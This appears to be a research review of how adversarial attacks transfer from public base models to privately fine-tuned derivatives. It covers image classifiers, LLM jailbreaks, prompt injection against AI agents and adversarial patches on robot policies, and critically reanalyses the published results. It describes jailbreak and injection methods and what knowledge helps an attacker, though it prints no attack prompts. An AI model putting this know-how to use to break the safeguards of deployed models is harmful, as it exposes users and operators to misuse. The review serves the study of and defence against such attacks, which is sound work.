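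On models fine-tuned for ten tasks, the pattern produced average error rates of 72.2% for a ResNet101 base, 77.8% for ResNet50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). These are total error rates, so they include mistakes the models would have made without the pattern. The rates also varied widely by task. For ResNet101, the error rate was above 90% on five of the ten tasks but only 11% and 15% on two others.

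Ban and Dong's comparison with older methods is more useful to an attacker than the averages, because it shows that choosing an attack by how well it works on the base model may mean choosing the wrong one. The older method that worked best on the ResNet101 base caused errors on 94.6% of pictures there, but on only 59.4% after fine-tuning. The simplest version of Ban and Dong's method caused errors on 37.4% of pictures on the base and 67.0% on the derived models.

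Even attacks on early layers do not work reliably on every base model. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried Ban and Dong's method on vision transformers pretrained in three different ways. After full fine-tuning, average success was 94.7% for transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, but 34.4% and 23.0% for the other two kinds. Their own attack looks for the layers that are easiest to disturb in each base model and prepares a separate alteration for every picture, which raised the three averages to 94.8%, 96.4% and 88.1%.

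Their attack also worked on tasks other than classification. It cut the average precision of an object detector from 51.5 to 35.6 and the score of a model that outlines objects from 48.1 to 15.5. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports similar attacks on captioning, image search and depth estimation, and *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) applies the idea to models that read brain signals.

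### Varying what the attacker knows

None of these studies varied the attacker's knowledge systematically. Arakelyan and colleagues did so in January 2025, with 352 derived models. They started from 21 public backbones, including old convolutional networks and small vision transformers, all of which had learned from images without human labels. From each backbone they trained classifiers that varied in three ways:

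- The dataset was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), Oxford Pets or Oxford Flowers.
- The tuning mode was either full, with every weight retrained, or limited to the new layers on top of a frozen backbone.
- The tuning depth was the number of new layers, either one or three.

That makes 16 versions of each backbone. Each version served in turn as the private target, with the other 15 as surrogates. A surrogate with the target's dataset and tuning mode but a different depth represents an attacker who knows everything except the depth. One that differs in all three represents an attacker who knows only the backbone.

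Arakelyan and colleagues report about 20,000 comparisons, but 16 versions of each of 21 backbones give only 21 × 16 × 15 = 5,040 pairs of surrogate and target. The 20,000 must therefore count many pairs several times, under different attacks. The pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in 30 of them, as surrogate or target.

For each pair, the researchers used the surrogate to prepare altered images and recorded how often the target mislabelled them. They compared this rate with the success rate of a white-box attack, which uses the target itself to prepare the images. If the surrogate's rate was only slightly lower, the surrogate was nearly as good as the target for preparing the attack.

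### Tuning mode, dataset and depth

The attack weakened most when the surrogate had the wrong tuning mode, less when it had the wrong dataset, and least when it had the wrong depth. Arakelyan and colleagues found the same order when they measured how far the attack shifted the target's predicted probabilities instead of counting errors.

The order makes sense given how fine-tuning changes a model. If the target has a frozen backbone, a surrogate with the same frozen backbone differs from it only in the layers on top, whereas retraining the whole surrogate changes its backbone too. The dataset matters because it determines which distinctions the surrogate learns. Training on flowers, for example, does little to make a classifier sensitive to the features that separate cats from dogs. The number of new layers matters less because it changes neither the backbone nor the labels.

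But the experiment measures how much a wrong guess weakens an attack, and the value of knowing a detail also depends on how hard it is to guess. The study has only two tuning modes, so an attacker who doesn't know which one the target's owner used could guess and be right half the time, or prepare attacks on one surrogate of each kind. The dataset is much harder to guess, because in practice the possibilities are almost endless. An attacker who could learn only one of the two might therefore choose the dataset. This is an inference from the study's design, and testing it would require an attacker who hedges between surrogates.

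The ranking also depends on how much of the target model its owner retrained. When the backbone was frozen, attacks through surrogates worked nearly as well as white-box attacks. When the owner had retrained all the weights, surrogate attacks were much weaker, and Arakelyan and colleagues found almost no relation between what the attacker knew and how well the attack worked.

A statistical test in the same paper supports this finding. The researchers measured how uncertain the target was about each attacked image, then analyzed which features of the target and the surrogate explained the variation. The F-statistic, a measure of the strength of each feature's effect, is near 1 when there is no effect. It was 1,239 for the target's tuning mode and 1,184 for its dataset, but only 0.5 and 5.0 for the same two features of the surrogate. This evidence is indirect, because uncertainty is not the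 same as error, but it suggests that how the owner built the target mattered far more than how closely the attacker copied it.

### The backbone without the rest

Arakelyan and colleagues then gave the attacker the backbone and nothing else. Their "backbone attack" takes a picture x and looks for an altered version x′ whose representation points in as different a direction as possible:

maximise 1 − cos(B(x), B(x′)), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

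B is the backbone and cos is cosine similarity. The search starts from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the two representations are identical and the gradient is zero. It then takes small steps, like an ordinary white-box attack. It needs no labels or surrogate model and, unlike Wang and colleagues' layer matching, no target image. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model outputs.

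On average, this simple attack did better than nearly all the attacks through surrogates, and it worked on both fully retrained targets and targets with frozen backbones. It also shifted the targets' predicted probabilities further than white-box attacks did. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that it beats a strong black-box attack and approaches white-box performance.

The first half of that conclusion is weak. The black-box attacker used an efficient random-search method but could send only ten queries per picture, and the paper says such methods typically need at least 1,000. The comparison shows that the backbone is worth more than ten queries but not how many more, which the owner of a service with a query limit would want to know.

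The second half is harder to judge because the paper presents most of its results as averages in figures. The exact success rates it gives are averages for each backbone and dataset, and they range widely:

| Dataset | Lowest backbone average | Highest backbone average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4% | 99.0% |
| Oxford Flowers | 24.9% | 49.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 44.1% | 50.1% |

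The highest average success rates on the two CIFAR datasets came from backbones trained by colouring black-and-white pictures. All five averaged 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and about 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. The attacked classifiers therefore did about as badly as random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes and 99% of the time with 100. The success rate also counts pictures that the target would have got wrong without the attack, so the averages don't show how much of the failure the attack caused. Among the other backbones, the highest CIFAR-10 average is 63.4%.

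### Backbone weights against "everything except the weights"

Arakelyan and colleagues claim that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything else about the target. To test this, they trained two sets of classifiers from a single backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained with a method called SwAV. Each classifier in one set had a twin in the other with the same dataset, tuning mode and depth. The twins differed only in batch size (the number of images the model processes between updates), which gave them different final weights. One set served as targets and the other as surrogates. On all four datasets, the backbone attack, prepared on the SwAV model alone, did at least as well as the attack through the twin.

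The experiment compares an attacker who has the backbone with one who has the backbone and the full recipe. Describing it as a contest between "weights" and "everything but the weights" is misleading, because the twins started from the same SwAV backbone as the targets. The attacker who supposedly lacked the weights therefore had the backbone's weights and lacked only the target's final ones.

Read that way, the result is still interesting, because it means that knowing the recipe added nothing to knowing the backbone. But extra information can't really make an attacker worse off, because the second attacker could ignore the recipe and run the backbone attack. Where the twin did worse, the cause must be the attack method. The attack through the twin is meant to change a label, while the backbone attack is meant to disturb the whole representation, which happened to transfer better. An attack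 that combined the backbone with knowledge of the recipe might beat both.

The experiment can't measure how much the backbone itself helps an attacker, because every attacker in it has the right one. Measuring that would require an attacker who knows the recipe but has the wrong backbone.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, come closer to supplying one. They worked with small ResNet-18 encoders (another word for backbones) trained on CIFAR-10 by ten different methods. They trained a second network to alter pictures so that the encoder represents them the same way as a single image chosen by the attacker, which avoids a new search for each picture. With the right encoder, and CIFAR-10 as both the attacker's data and the target's task, nearly every altered picture received the chosen label.

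Lei and colleagues then prepared the attack on one encoder and used it on classifiers built on others. Average success on the other encoders' classifiers was between 56% and 81%, depending on which encoder the attacker started from. Success for individual pairs of encoders ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. Using the wrong encoder therefore reduced success considerably on average, but sometimes hardly at all. These encoders had the same architecture and pretraining data, and a less similar substitute would probably do worse.

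### Does retraining every layer protect a model?

The best evidence that full retraining protects a model comes from Wang and colleagues' flower classifier, against which targeted attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time. Arakelyan and colleagues' surrogate attacks were also less effective against fully retrained targets. However, the results of their backbone attack don't support the claim that full retraining protects a model, and two other studies contradict it more strongly.

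Zheng and colleagues compared tuning methods on the same three vision transformers and ten tasks, using an attack that changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. Average error rates under attack were 95.2% for models adapted with LoRA, 95.3% with another method that trains small added modules, and 93.1% with full retraining. Full retraining made a much larger difference in a few cases. For one transformer fine-tuned to read house numbers, the error rate was 78.0% with LoRA but 37.1% with full retraining. Larger models may also have resisted the attack better, since the error rate averaged 75.3% on the largest of three fully retrained transformers and 93.1% on the smallest.

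Lei and colleagues' attack is harder because it has to produce a particular label. They retrained six of their encoders in full on STL-10, a ten-class image dataset, and the attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. However, those six didn't include the two encoders that had been hardest to attack on STL-10 when frozen.

| Attack | Aim | Backbone weights frozen | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
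| Wang and colleagues, faces and flowers | chosen label | 92.6% (faces) | 1.1% (flowers) |
| Wang and colleagues, ants and bees | chosen label | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| Lei and colleagues, six encoders on STL-10 | chosen label | 99.6–100% | 84–100% |
| Zheng and colleagues, ten tasks | any wrong label | 95.2% (LoRA) | 93.1% |
| Arakelyan and colleagues, surrogates | any wrong label | close to white-box | much weaker |
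| Arakelyan and colleagues, backbone attack | any wrong label | high | high |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much retraining changed each model. Lei and colleagues' encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten categories with STL-10, so the new task required little change, and Lei and colleagues report that the encoders' weights barely moved. Wang and colleagues' flower classifier was only 43.6% accurate with a frozen backbone, but 95.6% accurate with full retraining. The base model's features evidently didn't suit flowers, and the training had to change them substantially.

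The attacker's aim also matters. To get a chosen label by layer matching, the attacker has to move the altered picture close to a particular point in the derived model's representation, and drift can easily prevent that. An attacker who wants any error only has to move the picture far enough from where it started, in almost any direction. This would explain why Zheng and colleagues' attack survived full retraining on specialised tasks such as recognising car models and bird species. Even on the flower classifier, the untargeted attack worked more than a third of the time. The results fit this explanation, but none of these studies varied drift and aim separately.

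More fine-tuning doesn't always make a model safer, either. Ban and Dong tested a model as it trained on STL-10. After five passes through the data, it was 95.4% accurate on normal pictures and 55.0% accurate on pictures with their pattern added. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen 1.6 points on normal pictures but fallen to 29.0% on those with the pattern.

Most of these experiments lack an obvious control, a model with the same architecture and training data that didn't inherit the base model's weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) included one in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They trained a small network on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, prepared attacks on it, and tried them on networks trained on only 74 images from a second collection, USPS. Under the strongest attack, a USPS network trained from scratch stayed above 80% accuracy, while one fine-tuned from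 the MNIST network fell to 17.5%. When the MNIST and USPS networks were both fine-tuned from a third model, the USPS network kept 70.6% accuracy, so attacks were much less effective between networks that shared a base model than from a base model to a network fine-tuned from it.

Zhang and colleagues used a basic one-step attack on the parent's own labels, a kind of attack that almost never worked for Wang and colleagues. It probably worked here because both of Zhang and colleagues' networks sorted pictures into the same ten digits. A developer who fine-tunes a public model for the job it already does may therefore be exposed to much cruder attacks than one who gives it a new job. But when the attacker had full access to the target, the fine-tuned networks in these experiments held up better than those trained from scratch, in one case keeping 85.0% accuracy instead of 50.9%.

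## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Tan and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak prepared on a public chat model also works on private models fine-tuned from it. The results on image classifiers don't settle this question, because a jailbreak has to produce a coherent, harmful answer and not just an error.

### Forty private models

The researchers started from eight public chat models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on five public datasets. Two of the datasets contain general instructions, two contain programming tasks and one contains school mathematics problems. The fine-tuning changed all the weights but made only one pass through the data. When the researchers sent plain harmful requests to the 40 fine-tuned models, nearly all the requests failed, as they had on the original eight. Fine-tuning had therefore not worn away the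 safety training, so any successful attack would need another explanation.

The simulated attacker had no access to the target and used the base model to prepare a prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. A language model then judged whether the target's answer was harmful. Tan and colleagues' own method also used the other four fine-tuned versions of the base model as stand-ins for the target, to learn which prompts tend to still work after fine-tuning.

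The table gives the average success rate over the five models derived from each base model. The "language switching" column gives results for a method that exploits weaker safety training in some languages and requires no knowledge of the base model.

| Base model | Standard attack, full access to target | Standard attack, prepared on base | Language switching | Tan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
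| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 17.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 25.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 11.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 14.2% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.2% | 85.6% |

On models derived from Llama-2-7B, the new method beat the standard attack by 22 points, even though the standard attacker had full access to the target. The two attackers used different methods, so this result doesn't show that access is worthless. An attacker with full access could run the new method on the target itself, and when Tan and colleagues ran it on the Llama-2-7B base, it succeeded 87% of the time. Another existing method with full access to the target beat the new method on models derived from four of the eight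 bases.

### A stronger attack or better transfer?

Since Tan and colleagues count only prompts that work on both models, the transfer success rate is the success rate on the base multiplied by the share of those successes that also work on the target. For Llama-2-7B, that gives

standard attack: 24.4% = 45% × 54%
new method: 69.6% = 87% × 80%.

The new method's prompts do survive fine-tuning more often. But if only 54% of them had survived, the method would still have scored about 47%, so at least half of its advantage comes from being a stronger attack in the first place. (This assumes that the results on base and derived models come from comparable runs.)

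The same arithmetic explains the odd result for Llama-2-13B, where language switching scored 25.4% and the standard attack prepared on the base scored 9.4%. The standard attack had worked on only 24% of requests on the base, so few successes could transfer to the derivatives, and knowing the base helped the attacker little. On a second set of harmful requests, language switching also beat the standard attack on the derivatives of five of the eight bases.

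The success rates also depend on what counts as harmful. Two annotators read 50 answers from one model derived from Llama-2-7B, all of which the judge had marked as successes. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13. If only specific, usable content counted, the 69% success rate on that model would be about 51%. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) warn in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that weak judges substantially overestimate transfer.

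### Does the attacker need the right base model?

Testing whether an attack works better when prepared on the target's own base model requires keeping the method fixed and changing only the base, because comparing different methods can't isolate the base's effect. When Tan and colleagues did this with the standard attack, prompts prepared on the target's own base transferred significantly better than prompts prepared on an unrelated one.

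Their main results contain another such test, apparently by accident. They list one version of the standard attack among the methods that use no knowledge of the base, but its prompts came from a search on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2. These prompts succeeded 40.2% of the time against models derived from Llama-2-7B, compared with between 0.6% and 21.8% against the derivatives of the other seven bases. This is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base.

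Matching the base model matters less with Tan and colleagues' own method. They tried prompts from each base model on derivatives of the others, using only the versions fine-tuned on one general dataset. Success rates were usually highest when the bases matched, but many mismatched pairs still exceeded 60%. Prompts from Qwen-7B worked better on the DeepSeek derivative than on Qwen-7B's own. Prompts from Llama-2-13B did much worse on other models' derivatives, averaging about 37%. An attacker using this method with the wrong base would therefore often do better than one using the standard method with the right base.

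### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Tan and colleagues then asked whether the base model's representations already encode which prompts will transfer. They tested a large set of prompts on several fine-tuned models. They then trained a linear classifier on only the base model's representations of these prompts, to separate those that transferred from the rest with a single flat boundary. They tested the classifier on a fine-tuned model that had not been used to train it.

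For Llama-2-7B, the classifier's accuracy rose with depth and stayed around 75% or higher from about the 15th of the 32 layers. It held up even when the unseen model had been fine-tuned on mathematics and all the others on something else. Tan and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning preserves the part of the geometry that determines whether a jailbreak works, which fits the small drift other researchers have measured. Tan and colleagues' attack relies on this preserved geometry by steering prompts in the direction the classifier found.

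However, a classifier can predict transfer without detecting what causes it. Tan and colleagues' formula also counts a prompt that fails on the base model as one that doesn't transfer, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise prompts strong enough to work on any model. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong on the original model and if the two models have similar representations.

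Two non-linear classifiers predicted attack success slightly more accurately than the linear one (80.5% and 82.7%, against 77.4%), but attacks steered by them succeeded only 2% and 3% of the time, compared with 69% for the linear classifier. Accuracy alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a classifier has picked up something an attacker can use.

Knowing the developer's data hardly helped the attacker in these experiments, although using the wrong dataset had considerably weakened an attack on image classifiers. Against a model fine-tuned on programming, the attack succeeded 72% of the time when one of three stand-in models had also been fine-tuned on programming and 76% when none had. Using more stand-ins helped modestly, raising success from 59% with one to 67% with three in a test on another target. The developer's data likely matter less for jailbreaks because the refusals a jailbreak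 has to overcome were already in the base model, while an image attack has to cross boundaries between labels that the developer's data define.

### LoRA, preference training and quantisation

All the targets so far had been fully fine-tuned. Tan and colleagues also attacked versions of the general-instruction models that they had adapted by other methods or compressed.

| Derived model | From Llama-2-7B | Average over eight bases | Range |
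|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69% | 75.1% | 62–83% |
| LoRA | 72% | 77.0% | 66–85% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 62% | 66.9% | 54–76% |
| Full fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | 66% | 76.3% | 62–86% |
| Full fine-tuning, 4-bit weights | 70% | 73.5% | 57–82% |

LoRA made the models no safer, which is unsurprising because it trained only about 0.06% as many parameters as Llama-2-7B contains. Quantisation made little difference on average. Preference training, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours the higher-scoring ones, was the only change that helped with every base model, and it cut attack success by 5 to 13 points. This preference training was mild, though, because it wasn't aimed at jailbreaks and it penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. A developer who retrained the refusals might do better. Tan and colleagues' own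 defence disguises the base model's weights before fine-tuning begins.

Longer fine-tuning didn't protect the model much either. The researchers varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data for one Llama-2-7B derivative and found no consistent change in the attack's success. But all the training data were harmless, and a company that trains a model for months on its own material may change it far more than one of these datasets did.

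The evidence on larger models is more limited. The attack succeeded 56% to 64% of the time on derivatives of Llama-2-70B and 52% to 58% of the time on those of Llama-3-70B, but these derivatives were all fine-tuned with LoRA. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning at this size might give a different result.

*RouteHijack* (2026) provides independent evidence from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Text optimised on Mixtral-8x7B raised the success rate of harmful requests on a preference-trained descendant from 23.9% to 41.7%. When text was transferred between the Qwen1.5 chat model and a version adapted to how-to articles, the rate rose from 18.5% to 83.3%. Text optimised on the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B raised the rate on its reasoning sibling from 0.6% to 27.8%. The starting rates show how much of the success the attack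 added. Measuring how much of the increase depended on shared weights would require the same test with text optimised on an unrelated model.

### The same recipe with a different base

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing an attacker who knows the training recipe but has the wrong base model, a case missing from Arakelyan and colleagues' image experiment. They used 75 base models with one billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

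Each of the 150 resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated how closely the two matched in which prompts got past their refusals, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
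| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" means at least nine times in ten. Changing the pretraining run caused most of the drop, and also changing the data made little difference. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run. The figure was only 27% for pairs from different runs on the same data.

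Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run more than once with its original seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations still made the new runs diverge, and their correlation with the original and each other was only 0.844. So an attacker who knew the full training recipe and could afford to follow it would still not have a substitute for the original weights.

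But an attacker would choose the prompts most likely to work. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, they worked 99.4% as often on its twin, 93.1% as often on a model from another run on the same data, and 91.9% as often on a model trained on different data. The strongest jailbreaks therefore hardly require a shared base. The base is more useful for predicting which particular prompts will work, which would matter more to an attacker with only one or two attempts than to one with hundreds.

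The twins in this experiment are more alike than most base models and their derivatives, because they had the same safety training in a different order and were not fine-tuned for separate jobs. The prompts came from public collections, and the success of prompts optimised on one model might depend more on ancestry. The judge missed many refusals, so its average compliance rate of 52.8% fell to 27.8% after correction against human labels. When the authors themselves labelled answers from four of the models, the twins still agreed more closely than models from different runs.

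### Belonging to a family is not the same as sharing a base

Models in the same family, such as Qwen or Llama, don't always share starting weights. Fine-tuning keeps the shape of every weight matrix, so a model with 32 billion parameters can't be a fine-tuned copy of one with 4 billion. The two may share a vocabulary, much of their training data and their maker's methods, but in their starting weights they are more like Chang and colleagues' models from separate runs than like their twins.

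In an accidental test by Tan and colleagues, prompts prepared on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B did worst on derivatives of Llama-2-13B, at 0.6%, even though that model belongs to the same family.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how well a different kind of attack, prompt injection, transfers within a model family. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, document or web page, hoping an AI agent will read it and carry it out. The researchers used simulated workplaces in which software checks whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, such as by sending a message or moving money. They prepared attacks on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

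| Target | Attack tailored to one task | One attack for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Having a model from the same family seems to help the attacker, but much less than having the target model itself. The drop from 61.3% is large partly because Hofer and colleagues tested transfer on only 20 combinations of user task and attack, which they chose because the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. Over all 80 combinations in their main experiment, the tailored attack succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time.

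The results for the larger Qwen models also lack a baseline for how often the models obey a plain hidden instruction with no optimised text around it. Qwen3-4B did so about 20% to 25% of the time in two of the four simulated workplaces. If Qwen3-32B did the same, some of its 24.7% did not come from transfer. The targets outside the Qwen family were all commercial models with strong safety training, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a different model family from the effect of that training. Small open-weight models from other developers would have been a better control.

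In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on other models. The average success rates show no clear advantage for attacks within the Qwen family: 41.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 41.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 56.3% on Yi-6B. The newer Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate among the main results, at 60.6%, but this may not be a family effect, because the model was also easier to jailbreak with the starting prompts, before any optimisation.

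| Target | Starting prompts | Prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 |

The two Qwen models gained 23 and 25 points, and the others gained 20 to 28, which suggests that being in the family made almost no difference. This result may disagree with that of Hofer and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of text. The transferred attacks of Hofer and colleagues surrounded the instruction with strings that look like noise, which probably depend on fine details of the source model. Wu and colleagues started from readable prompts, whose tricks may work on any model that can interpret them. Neither study tested this explanation.

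### Newer models and attacks that need no shared base

Tests on more recent models also suggest that some attacks transfer between models with no common ancestor. *MJ* (2026) describes a language model trained to jailbreak others over several turns of conversation. It learned by attacking GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and then succeeded about 98% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no further training. This result isn't comparable with the transfer of a fixed prompt, because the attacker can react to its target's answers, but chatbot defenders have to worry about both. *REPRO* (2026) describes attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 that often still worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, though it does not measure how often.

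Neither result answers Tan and colleagues' question for a 2026 model. Answering it would require a recent base model, several models derived from it through different training, and an unrelated base model for comparison.

Being able to query the target also helps an attacker. Angell and colleagues found that training a surrogate only on the target's harmless answers made jailbreaks prepared on it transfer better, so an attacker who can't identify the base may be able to approximate it. When Tan and colleagues combined the right base with queries to the target, their success rate on Llama-2-7B derivatives rose from 66–78% to 75–85%. Two older methods that used only queries had success rates of 0–5%.

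The advantage of knowing the base in that last comparison may depend on how capable the attacker's own tools are. Hofer and colleagues adapted one of those two query-only methods to prompt injection and had GPT-5 write the attacks. The method succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice the rate of the method that used the model's weights. When the weaker GPT-5 mini wrote the attacks, the rate fell to 36.6%, and the rate for a single attack meant to work across many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. As the models that write attacks improve, a public copy of the base may matter less to attackers who can query the target freely, while remaining valuable to those who can't.

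## Experiments on robots, web agents and other vision-language systems

Many robots that follow written instructions run on a vision-language model that developers have fine-tuned to output movements instead of text. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model, or a robot policy. The public model it was fine-tuned from can help an attacker in the same way a public chat model can, except that the attack has to reach the robot through its camera.

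### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

*OpenVLA* (2024) adapts one such model, Prismatic-7B, to control a robot. At each step the robot needs seven numbers, which set the movement and rotation of its hand and the opening of its gripper. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary. The model learned to predict seven of these tokens from a camera image and an instruction, just as it had earlier learned to predict text.

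The developers trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes and made 27 passes through the data, whereas language models are usually trained with one or two. They also retrained the vision encoder, which they found crucial for good performance. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also describes the training as end to end. An attacker who has only Prismatic-7B is therefore attacking a policy whose layers were all retrained.

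### A patch prepared on the ancestor alone

Pang and colleagues tested such an attacker in October 2026. The attacker had the ancestor and some public pictures of robot scenes with instructions, but couldn't query the policy and had no other policy to practise on. The attack was a square pattern, like a printed sticker, that covered 5% of the camera image.

Pang and colleagues optimised the patch for two effects, which worked best in combination. At the projector's output, the patch pushes the representation of every part of the image away from what it would otherwise be. Deeper in the language model, it weakens the evidence for words that matter to the instruction, such as the name of the object to pick up. The researchers measured this evidence as h·w, where h is the representation of a part of the image and w is the vector the model uses to output the word.

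The tests used LIBERO, a simulator with 40 tabletop tasks, and each policy attempted each task 50 times. OpenVLA and UniVLA are built on Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 is built on Google's PaliGemma-3B. The table shows how often the policies completed their tasks.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
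| Optimised on the policy's ancestor | 33.2% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

More than half of the drop in OpenVLA's and UniVLA's success rates came from simply having a patch in view. The optimised patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 35.6 points, but a patch of random noise lowered it by 19.8, so the optimisation accounts for only 15.8. For UniVLA, it accounts for 21.6 of 47.1 points. The optimisation's effect is still substantial, since both policies succeeded about a third less often with the optimised patch than with the random one.

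The attacker hardly needed to know what the robot's surroundings looked like. When Pang and colleagues optimised patches on real-world recordings, success rates in the simulator fell to 32.9% and 46.85%, almost the same as with patches optimised on LIBERO images.

Pang and colleagues also conclude that the attack is strongest on tasks that require locating an object precisely. On OpenVLA, success on those tasks was 27.2 points lower than with a random patch, compared with 8.3 points lower on long, multi-step tasks. But OpenVLA completed only 21.5% of the long tasks with a random patch, so success on them could not have fallen by more than 21.5 points. Relative to the random-patch results, success fell by 41% on the precise-location tasks and 39% on the long ones. On UniVLA, success fell slightly more on the long tasks (30.6 points) than on the precise-location tasks (29.6 points), so the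 conclusion looks weak.

### Does the attacker need the right ancestor?

Pang and colleagues kept the target and the method fixed and changed only the model on which they prepared the patch. Patches from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which shares Prismatic's Llama 2 language backbone but has a different vision encoder, left OpenVLA with a 43.78% success rate. Patches from PaliGemma, which is largely unrelated to OpenVLA, left it with 48.73%, about the same as random noise. The LLaVA patches thus gave the attacker about a third of the advantage that patches from Prismatic, OpenVLA's true ancestor, did.

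This is good evidence that the choice of ancestor matters, and it suggests that sharing a language backbone isn't enough. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from inherited weights rather than similar design. Separating the two effects would require another model with Prismatic's architecture but independently trained weights.

An attacker with a different robot policy may not need the target's ancestor. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimised a patch on a policy called FastWAM and tried it unchanged on four others. On OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, the patch cut the success rate from 96.25% to 49.25%, while a random patch cut it to 87.5%.

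The gain over a random patch is much larger than the one Pang and colleagues got from the ancestor, but they placed their patch at a random spot in the image, while Liu and colleagues put theirs on the table under an object the robot had to handle. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to three other places on the table, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 75% to 86% of the time. Placement may therefore explain some of the difference between the studies, and an attacker with the ancestor might also do better by choosing the spot.

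### Why did the attack fail on π0.5?

On π0.5, patches from the ancestor did only one point more damage than random noise. This policy produces its movements differently from OpenVLA. According to *π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced it, the developers first trained a vision-language model on robot and web data, with movements represented as tokens. They then added a smaller network, the action expert, which generates movements by a method called flow matching. The action expert starts with a sequence A of random numbers and refines it in ten steps:

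A ← A + (1/10) · v(A, o).

Here o stands for the robot's observations and instruction, and v is the network's estimate of the direction in which a sensible movement lies.

Pang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. Training may have changed so many of PaliGemma's weights that a patch designed to confuse PaliGemma no longer confuses π0.5, or the ten refinement steps may remove the disturbance before it reaches the robot's arm. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes only one flow-matching policy and they didn't measure how far that policy's representations had moved from PaliGemma's.

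Heavy retraining can't be the full explanation, since OpenVLA's developers also retrained the whole model and the attack still worked. The developers of π0.5 even kept web data in the last stage of training to preserve the model's visual and semantic abilities, but a model's representations can change while its abilities remain. *SGMR* (2026) reports that policies drifted considerably from the π0.5 base when fine-tuned further on robot demonstrations, and the version that Pang and colleagues attacked had also been fine-tuned further.

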